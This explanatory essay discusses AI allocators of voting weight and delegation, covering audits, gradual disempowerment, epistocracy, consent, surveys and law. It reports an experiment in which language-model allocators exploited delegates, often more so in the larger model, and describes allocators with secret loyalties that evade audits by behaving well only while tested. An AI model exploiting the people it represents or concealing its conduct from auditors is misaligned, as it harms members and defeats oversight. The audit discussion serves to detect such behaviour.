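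Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, 1,988 of the decisions that Luna had faced as a centre. Sol started new exploitation in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, its written explanations mostly emphasized that new or returning members would replace those who left, while Luna's mostly emphasized the higher costs that would follow. These explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions, but Sol's do point to a real weakness in relying on departures to deter exploitation.

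The experiment's instructions told each agent to maximize its own payoff and called exploitation "alternative treatment", which made it sound harmless. The results therefore do not show that AI systems will act against the people they represent. Nobody would knowingly give a public allocator such instructions, so the results are more relevant to an allocator whose owner profits from its decisions, or to one that has learned a similar goal in training. They suggest that a more capable model won't necessarily treat people better, and that several competing centres don't guarantee fair treatment.

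In some ways, real users would have less protection than the agents did. The agents always knew when a centre had exploited them, whereas someone whose voting weight is 4% too low would probably never notice. According to the formula, if exploitation led to a permanent departure less than about 4% of the time, even a centre with a single delegate would gain by exploiting it. Losing one user would also matter little to a company with a million. Shorter commitments help, because if delegates could leave after every round, the largest group in which the centre did better by being honest would rise from seven members to 16.

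### What audits can do

Publishing the allocation rule before each vote, along with a digital fingerprint of the software, would let members check that nobody had changed it. If the rule is a formula and its inputs are available, they can also recalculate the weights. Publication is a weaker check when a language model sets the weights directly, because the published instructions show what the operator asked for, but the model may have learned to pursue a different goal.

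Another easy check is to rerun each tally with equal weights. If the result stays the same, any bias in the weights made no difference to that decision. If it changes, the organizers can publish both results and review the case. A single reversal would prove nothing, even in an important vote. But suppose the two counts disagree in eight of 100 ballots, and all eight times the allocator's weights gave the owner the result it wanted. If either direction were equally likely, the chance of this would be one in 256. That would justify an investigation, though the owner might simply agree with the better-informed voters.

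If an allocator routes delegations, the organizers can rerun the count with each vote going to a random delegate from the voter's own list. If it casts votes for absent people, the organizers need to ask a sample of those people directly, because weighting all votes equally would not correct a ballot that misrepresents someone's view.

Auditors can also test the allocator by planting pairs of invented profiles that are identical except that one person supports the wall and the other supports the pumps. If each rating varies randomly by about 10%, about 26 pairs are enough to show an average bias of 8.3% clearly. A secret loyalty that operates only under rare conditions is much harder to find. If it affects one case in 1,000, a test of 1,000 random cases has a 37% chance of missing it, and a test of 3,000 still has a 5% chance. An allocator that recognized the test could also behave well until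 it was over.

A clean audit result may not last, because the system can change afterward. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines the "mis-evolution" of agents as they expand their own memory and tools. An allocator that keeps learning about its members would regularly need new tests, and the auditors would need to keep the planted cases private.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that the number of AI decisions, the opacity of the systems and limited access to them can each overwhelm oversight. An allocator that sets weights for 1,000 people in 100 ballots a year makes 100,000 decisions. The researchers recommend keeping decision records and buying from more than one supplier. With complete records, auditors could rerun every tally and concentrate on the few results that changed. A second allocator from another supplier could reveal one company's bias,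 but not a bias that both models share.

None of this helps much if the people the allocator ranks can also rewrite its rule, as Ray Dalio did at Bridgewater, according to Copeland's disputed account. The operator should have no stake in the votes, and the members should choose the auditor. If the operator pays the auditor and can end the contract, the auditor has a reason to avoid finding problems. Separating these roles also makes secret loyalty harder to arrange, because the owner would have to deceive or recruit more people.

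### Gradual disempowerment

People could gradually lose control even if an audit found that an allocator follows its instructions, has no secret loyalty and treats everyone alike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to society as a whole without a coup or a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

People influence governments and economies by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems cannot run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, many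 more governments could be in that position.

Competition would push companies and governments to replace people with AI even if their leaders had doubts. Companies that grew rich by doing so could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder to stop. Making each AI system obey its designer would not solve the problem, because obedient systems could still make people unnecessary.

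AI delegates could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. A DAO that needs a quorum has to persuade its members to take part. If AI delegates can meet the quorum, its leaders no longer have to hold calls or explain their proposals, even if every delegate votes exactly as its user would. This loss is modest compared with the permanent disempowerment of humanity that Kulveit and colleagues fear, and an allocator would be only a small part of the causes they describe. Their argument is more useful as a reason to ask what else people's participation was achieving than as a forecast for any particular voting system.

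Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but, in Jedlička's view, omit feedback that would restrain it. People interpret what is happening to them, organize, and fight over it, so the danger is unlikely to grow steadily without serious opposition. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke major conflict before the technology arrived.

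Arbitrum offers some support for this view, since its members took away most of the voting power of Event Horizon's pool after the project turned to AI agents. But they could do this because they still held most of the votes. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection, arguing that pressure in one part of society weakens people's ability to resist in another, as when companies use their profits to shape public opinion.

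Self-reinforcing weights would weaken opposition more directly. In the earlier example, 51 people could have defeated a proposal to keep the allocator before the first round, but after twenty rounds even 69 might not be enough. A group could protect itself by regularly holding an equal-weight vote on whether to keep the allocator. The 45 members of the old minority would then need only six others to remove it, however many rounds had passed.

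## Whether an unequal say can be legitimate

An equal-weight vote would let people remove an allocator they distrusted, but its decisions would bind them until then. Suppose the flood committee's allocator works as intended, and the committee chooses pumps over a wall because the engineers have extra votes. The wall's supporters may agree that engineers know more about floods and still ask why that entitles anyone to extra votes.

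### The case for unequal votes

In 1861 the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving every citizen at least one vote and educated citizens several. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), finds two motives for the proposal. Mill feared that the largest class, which was also the least educated, could pass laws in its own interest without having to persuade anyone else. He also thought political institutions should recognize that some opinions are worth more than others.

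Suppose 200 of a town's 1,000 voters have degrees and get three votes each, while everyone else gets one. Voters with degrees then hold 600 of the 1,400 votes, so a proposal they all support needs only 101 other voters to pass, which means 301 people can outvote 699.

Estlund opposes Mill's plan but calls it formidable. Aristotle pointed out that the wisest few may decide less well than a larger group that includes them, just as the best student in a class would score lower on a test than the top several working together. Mill's plan keeps the larger group while giving more weight to knowledge. It also only requires identifying the educated, not the wise.

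In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Brennan argues for taking votes away from incompetent people instead of giving extra votes to the educated. He starts with a jury that ignores the trial and convicts the defendant, and thinks it would be unjust to enforce that verdict even if it happened to be correct. He generalizes this into a "competence principle" that nobody should lose life, liberty or property, or have their prospects seriously changed, by a decision forced on them when the people who made it were incompetent or morally unreasonable, or made it in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

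Elections also have high stakes, and citizens can't opt out of the result. Brennan concludes that they have a right to a competent electorate. He suggests an exam, similar to a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates.

The jury theorem weakens the jury analogy because it shows that a large group can be reliable even if each member is often wrong. Brennan's principle also requires each individual to be competent, but a defendant would have less to complain about if the jury as a whole were almost always right. The analogy is stronger when voters make the same mistakes.

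### Who counts as competent

Estlund grants that some people would rule more wisely than others, but he questions how a state could justify giving them more power. He assumes that any such justification must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, or in his terms, open to no "qualified" objection. An objection can be mistaken and still qualify, but one such as "this arrangement doesn't make me king" does not.

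A society in which only some people are educated shouldn't necessarily give those people more votes, even if all reasonable people would agree that a well-educated population will rule more wisely than one without a good education. The educated people may also share biases that cancel out the benefit of their education. Estlund calls this the demographic objection and considers it one of the best reasons for rejecting the literacy tests once used in the American South.

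Reweighting votes can correct an unrepresentative sample only for biases that the allocator knows about and can measure. Suppose a town has 100 riverside residents and 100 hill residents, and 80 from the riverside but only 40 from the hill pass a test on floods. Doubling the votes of the 40 gives both areas the same weight. However, the hill residents who passed may be unlike their neighbours, for example because many of them work for a pump manufacturer. An allocator could correct for occupation too, but some biases, such as hidden racism, may be impossible to measure, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Estlund argues that suspicion of such biases is often reasonable, given how earlier societies justified unequal power, and that a reasonable suspicion is enough to reject the scheme.

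An AI allocator could check for far more biases than Mill could. But it could also introduce new ones, and people who could not see how it rated them would have more reason to be suspicious. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens argue that choosing voters by observed competence will often produce a biased electorate. Their argument applies directly to an allocator that relies on test scores or past votes.

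Estlund's standard is very demanding, and he doesn't say exactly which objections qualify. He acknowledges that excluding children from voting, which he supports, poses a serious challenge to his argument. The argument also doesn't show that votes should be equal, so equal votes need some other defence. If someone claimed that equal votes lead to better decisions because rural voters have special insight, the same objection would apply, since rural voters may have hidden biases too.

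### Equal votes and equal status

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people disagree about what justice requires, and that each person tends to see it in a way that favours their own interests. They therefore cannot tell from the laws alone whether society treats them as equals, but they can all see whether they have an equal vote. If the state gives some citizens less say because it considers their judgment inferior, those citizens have good reason to think that it takes their interests less seriously, even if the resulting laws are good.

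Niko Kolodny's *Rule Over None* (2014) is mainly concerned that nobody should be another person's social inferior. If some people have more power over decisions that everyone must obey, the others risk becoming their subordinates. Equal opportunity to influence those decisions protects against this. Someone who loses an equal vote does not become anyone's subordinate, because the winners had no greater opportunity to influence the result.

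On this view, an AI that sets voting weights may be more objectionable than one that makes a decision itself, because the weights put some citizens above others. An AI that decided alone would not rank citizens this way, although whoever controlled it would stand above everyone else.

These arguments are strongest for decisions about values and for institutions that govern much of a person's life. They allow experts to advise on facts before an equal vote.

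### Brennan's replies

Brennan denies that anyone has a basic right to a share of political power. A vote gives people a say over everyone else's lives as well as their own, and he thinks that power over others needs a justification. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, he argues that a concern for fair procedures would not lead to universal equal suffrage anyway, and that some forms of epistocracy avoid the demographic objection altogether.

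Estlund says that epistocrats commit an "expert/boss fallacy". Knowing what someone should eat doesn't give a nutritionist the right to control their diet. Brennan replies that he doesn't need to make experts into bosses, because he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses.

That answers Estlund's point, but the argument might then justify only a minimum standard for voting. It gives no reason to award ten votes to someone far above that standard, as a log-odds rule would. Most allocators that set weights would therefore need a different defence.

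For the sake of argument, Brennan accepts that reasonable people could reject any voter exam. A voter who knows little about the candidates but follows a well-informed sister's advice might fail and still vote well. Someone might also think that the candidates' records on civil liberties matter so much in a particular election that voters don't need to know any economics. But he points out that voting ages also exclude some capable teenagers and admit many incapable adults, yet few people consider them a terrible injustice. He thinks an exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries, so the exam is the lesser injustice if those are the only choices.

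Unlike a voting age, which nearly everyone eventually reaches, an exam might exclude some people all their lives. Brennan responds that anyone willing to make the effort could pass. The effort would be greater for people with poor schooling or two jobs, and he accepts that disadvantaged groups might fail more often. He blames this on the injustice that held them back, not on the exam. But those who failed would lose one means of correcting that injustice.

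Citizens could study for a public competence exam and retake it. If an AI allocator instead inferred competence from years of messages and past votes, a person with a low rating might not know what to improve.

### Delegation that people choose

Representative democracy also gives some people more power than others. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that when it works well, it puts more knowledgeable people in power while avoiding both Estlund's demographic objection and the objection that people disagree about who is competent. Voters decide for themselves whom to trust, so no official ranking of citizens is needed.

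Liquid democracy extends that freedom. Blum and Zuber's *Liquid Democracy* (2016) presents it as a way to combine direct participation with a very flexible form of representation. GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens*, which proposes a citizens' assembly on this model, quotes Blum and Zuber's list of its defining features. The most relevant here is "instant recall" of a delegated vote.

If the treasurer of the flood committee delegates their vote to the hydrologist, the hydrologist has two votes and the treasurer has none. But both started with one, and the treasurer can take theirs back tomorrow. Only the treasurer has judged the hydrologist wiser, and only on a single issue, so nobody else needs to agree. Estlund's objections and the worry about status are therefore much weaker here, provided people can really take their votes back.

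Some of the worry remains for people who don't delegate. If 60 of a town's 100 voters choose the same delegate, the other 40 face someone who can outvote them all, and they never agreed to that. A defender of delegation can reply that the result would be the same if the 60 cast their own votes and followed the delegate's advice. This reply is weaker if the 60 have stopped paying attention, because they won't notice when the delegate votes in a way they might have rejected had they voted themselves.

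### When an AI chooses or infers consent

When an AI chooses the delegate, whether this defence still works depends on what the voter agrees to. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) assesses AI governance in terms of explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent. All three could arise in the treasurer's case.

- **Explicit consent:** The AI suggests the hydrologist, and the treasurer approves the choice. This is close to ordinary delegation, although the AI influences the result through the candidates it shows and the order in which it lists them.
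- **Tacit consent:** The AI announces that the hydrologist will get the vote unless the treasurer objects within a week. Silence means something only if the treasurer saw the message, understood it and could easily refuse.
- **Hypothetical consent:** The AI predicts that the treasurer would agree and transfers the vote without asking.

Tacit consent is hard to rely on in practice. Hardly any Habermolt users corrected the opinions their agents gave on their behalf, and many probably never looked at them.

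Hypothetical consent is weaker still. A correct prediction is evidence of what the treasurer wants, but it isn't permission. A bank that knows a customer would approve a payment still needs the customer's authorization. Better predictions would send fewer people's votes to the wrong delegate, but they still wouldn't be consent.

Estlund's objections also apply here. The allocator sends the vote to the hydrologist because it has judged the hydrologist more competent, or closer to the treasurer's views, and the treasurer could reasonably dispute either judgment. The right to take the vote back helps only if the vote then returns to the treasurer. If the allocator picks another delegate instead, the treasurer still has no say.

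### Whether an AI's judgment should bind people

Some governments are prepared to let an AI make decisions outright. *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports that Albania's government announced an AI avatar would select all its suppliers, in contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year. The government wanted to eliminate corruption and bias by removing human discretion.

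Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue against binding uses like this when an AI is supposed to express what the public wants. They study systems that collect people's opinions and summarize them as a collective judgment. They think this summary should work like a compass, showing a group possible directions without fixing its route.

One of their reasons is that a group often has no single will for an AI to discover. In their example, seven people rank three options:

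| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

Suppose seven people rank three options. Option A gets four first choices, B gets two and C gets one, so A wins if only first choices count. But B is the second choice of the other five people, so if a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, B beats A by nine points to eight. Both methods are defensible. An AI that announced "the group wants A" would have chosen a method, perhaps without anyone noticing.

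Revel and Pénigaud acknowledge that ordinary voting has the same problem, so they need further reasons to treat an AI's result differently. They point out that people can understand how a vote works and see that each person counts once. People cannot check that a language model gave everyone's views equal attention, so they cannot give informed consent to the method. This is a good objection to a model that writes a summary and turns it into law. It is weaker against an allocator that applies a short published formula, which anyone can check.

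Revel and Pénigaud also argue that a language model cannot take responsibility. An official can explain a decision and face blame for it, while a model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything. A law could make the AI's operator answerable instead, which would help anyone harmed, but the operator might be unable to explain why the AI chose one option over another.

Their remaining argument concerns deference. Voters authorize a representative conditionally and can withdraw their support. If people came to believe that an AI was far wiser than they were, they might feel unqualified to disagree with it, and their authorization would in effect become unconditional. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes the related point that theories of political authority assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar mental abilities. The deference argument gets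 stronger as AI improves, whereas the others might weaken if models became easier to understand.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, set a similar limit. They want AI to translate, summarize and help people discuss issues, but they reject both replacing human choice with machine judgment and letting people transfer their votes through liquid democracy. Their view is stricter than the defence of delegation above, because it would rule out the treasurer's freely chosen delegate as well as one an AI picked.

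Keeping AI advisory may achieve less than supporters of these proposals hope. If a council accepted every AI summary without studying it, the summaries would in practice be binding, and the council would keep only formal authority. The distinction between advisory and binding AI matters most when the council has the time and information to disagree, and sometimes does.

Other philosophers are more open to AI having political authority. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, examines the claim that rule by algorithm is illegitimate because people cannot see how it works. Volkov argues that secrecy makes human rule illegitimate because it leads rulers to violate their duties and the public's rights. Algorithms do not seem to have duties in the same sense, so the usual standards apply to them with less force. This removes one argument against rule by algorithm, but it does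 not give anyone a reason to obey it. The people who install and run an algorithm still have duties, and hiding how it works could violate those duties.

Lebrun (2026), in *Training Data in AI Decision-Making*, thinks that AI decision-makers shouldn't be excluded from politics in advance, since people already trust AI in aviation safety and medical diagnosis. But people mostly agree on the goals in those fields, so the examples are a limited guide to politics. Lebrun also proposes weighting the value-laden information an AI receives by how much each decision affects the people concerned. If 30 riverside residents each counted five times as much as 70 others, they would outweigh the others 150 to 70. Unlike Mill's scheme, this doesn't rank people's judgment, so nobody is insulted by being called incompetent. But someone must still decide how much a flood affects each person, and those with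 less weight may dispute the answer.

Rule by even a wise and impartial AI might deprive people of the chance to achieve something morally good together. Donahue argues this in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, while accepting that the common objections to epistocracy (rule by the knowledgeable) may not apply to AI. For example, if a town's residents debated their flood defences and agreed to protect the poorest street, they would have achieved something together that they would not have achieved by following an AI's order to protect it. Some people might gladly give up that achievement for a better flood defence.

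### What people say they would accept

In the ninth round of its Global Dialogue survey, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI's role in democracy. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf, and only 8.4% wanted to delegate those decisions to humans. Another 49.7% wanted to make the decisions themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues.

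Of the 1,007 respondents who were asked about AI representatives, 26.6% would let one present their arguments and 9.5% would be comfortable sending one to a meeting in their place. Of the 1,040 who were asked about their own influence, 45.8% felt their opinion mattered little or not at all in the setting most important to them. Many people therefore want humans to keep making decisions even though they doubt their own participation has much effect.

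Some people may believe that an AI would make better decisions than humans and still not want it to decide. Even when asked to suppose that an AI decided more accurately than humans, 65.8% of respondents said that it should never set the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said that it should never decide a criminal sentence. Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives.

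The participants came from an online recruitment service, and 67% were under 35, so these percentages may not hold for the general public. The published results don't cover AI-set voting weights or AI-chosen delegates. The low support for delegation to humans suggests that part of the resistance is unrelated to AI.

A harder test is whether people accept a decision after losing. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 181 Americans. Half the participants first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. About half of each group could then use a display that showed where other people stood and played recordings of them describing relevant experiences. Everyone voted on three proposals, including a $30 hourly minimum wage, and the software always announced a result that went against the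 participant.

The table gives the display's effects in standard deviations. In the statistical model used, they apply to people who had not had an interview.

| Outcome | Effect of the display | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
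| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |

The first two effects are large, and the other two fall just short of the usual 5% significance threshold. The display had no clear effect on people's support for the policies, so they seem to have accepted defeat more readily without changing their minds.

Among people who did not see the display, the interview made participants feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on most other outcomes. It also seemed to reduce the display's benefits, since the display's estimated effect on trust was only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed participants felt more invested in the process and reacted more strongly to losing. That would be a problem for AI delegates that interview their users. But the interviewed participants had agreed to two sessions a week apart, while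 the others were new recruits, so the groups may have differed from the start.

The experiment also shows how far trust can diverge from legitimacy, because the display made people trust a decision that their votes could not have changed. The researchers had fixed every result in advance and chosen the profiles in the display to match. One participant who had not seen the display said of the process, correctly, "it's rigged". Another, who had seen it, suspected that the percentages were not real but was reassured by hearing their own recording.

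In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt criticize research that equates legitimacy with public acceptance or with qualities such as accuracy and efficiency. They look instead to consent, public reason and democratic authorization. Surveys and experiments can show whether people will tolerate an allocator, which matters to anyone running one, but skilful presentation could raise acceptance without giving anyone a better reason to obey.

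### Voting law in the United States

American courts have rejected many unequal voting schemes. In *Gray v. Sanders* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down Georgia's system of counting primary votes by county, which gave voters in small rural counties far more influence. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), it required both houses of state legislatures to have districts of roughly equal population. The Court compared unequal districts to a law that multiplied some citizens' votes by two, five or ten, and found it inconceivable that such a law could be constitutional. An allocator that set weights in a state election would multiply votes in almost exactly this way.

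The principle has exceptions. The Constitution gives every state two senators, whatever its population. In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), the Court allowed a California water district to restrict voting to landowners and weight their votes by the value of their land. It reasoned that the district had a narrow purpose and mainly affected landowners. Justice William Douglas objected that one company could control the board, while residents whose homes might flood had no vote. Under the Court's reasoning, a flood authority might have more freedom to weight votes than a town council, but the Court based the exception on people's stake in the decisions, not their competence.

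Congress has separately banned competence tests for voters. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that states could require voters to be literate if they applied the rule fairly. Congress then suspended literacy tests in much of the South through the Voting Rights Act of 1965, extended the ban to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975. The ban also covers tests of educational achievement or knowledge of a particular subject, so Brennan's exam would be illegal. A rule that people could vote only if registered voters vouched for them, which resembles an extreme form of peer rating, would also be illegal. It is less clear that the ban's wording covers a scheme like Mill's, which takes away nobody's only vote, but such a scheme would still have to overcome the equal-population cases.

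### The EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates the AI system instead of the voting weight. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, which are legal but require safeguards such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Two of these uses matter most for AI systems that allocate decision rights.

One entry covers AI that employers use to decide on promotions or dismissals, to assign tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to evaluate workers' performance. Software that produced ratings like Bridgewater's would probably qualify if it used AI and the ratings affected people's jobs. The European Commission gives a similar example from recruitment, in which an AI scores applicants' answers and the scores determine who gets an interview. It is less clear whether the entry covers ratings that only weight votes in meetings.

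The other entry covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes systems whose output people don't encounter directly, such as software for organizing a campaign. A personal agent that recommended candidates would probably be covered. An allocator that changed voting weights without voters seeing it would affect the outcome more directly, but its operator might argue that it is excluded because voters never saw its output. European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that it is very difficult to bring any AI application into this category.

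Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that don't materially influence a decision. An adviser whose recommendations managers always followed would have trouble qualifying on that ground. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption either, and an allocator profiles people when it scores their competence.

None of these safeguards is mandatory yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) says the regulation took effect on 27 July. The rules for both entries will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

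### Organizations that people can leave

Private organizations have much more freedom than states to give people unequal votes, and most companies and DAOs already do. Someone who dislikes the rule can refuse to join, or can sell their stake and leave. A citizen cannot do that when a state makes a bad decision, which is a large part of Brennan's argument for demanding competence. The option to leave also weakens the argument from status, because having few votes in one of many voluntary groups need not make anyone a social inferior.

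This kind of consent covers only the rule people agreed to. The Arbitrum delegate who objected to the pool's switch to AI agents could leave but had not agreed to the switch. If Copeland's disputed account is right, Bridgewater's employees were in the same position when the rating formula changed.

Leaving can also be difficult. An employee may depend on the job for a visa or a pension. Holders who lock up tokens in House of Stake to gain voting power are the least able to sell. Even holders who can sell may do so too late. If a bad decision cuts the value of $1,000 in tokens by 20%, the holder can leave with only $800. Advance notice of a new allocation rule, and a chance to leave before it takes effect, would make consent more meaningful.

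The freedom to leave doesn't help people outside the organization. Suppose a private company owns the land where the sea wall would stand, and its shareholders let an allocator weight their votes on whether to build it. Shareholders who dislike the result can sell their shares, but the families who would live behind the wall own none.
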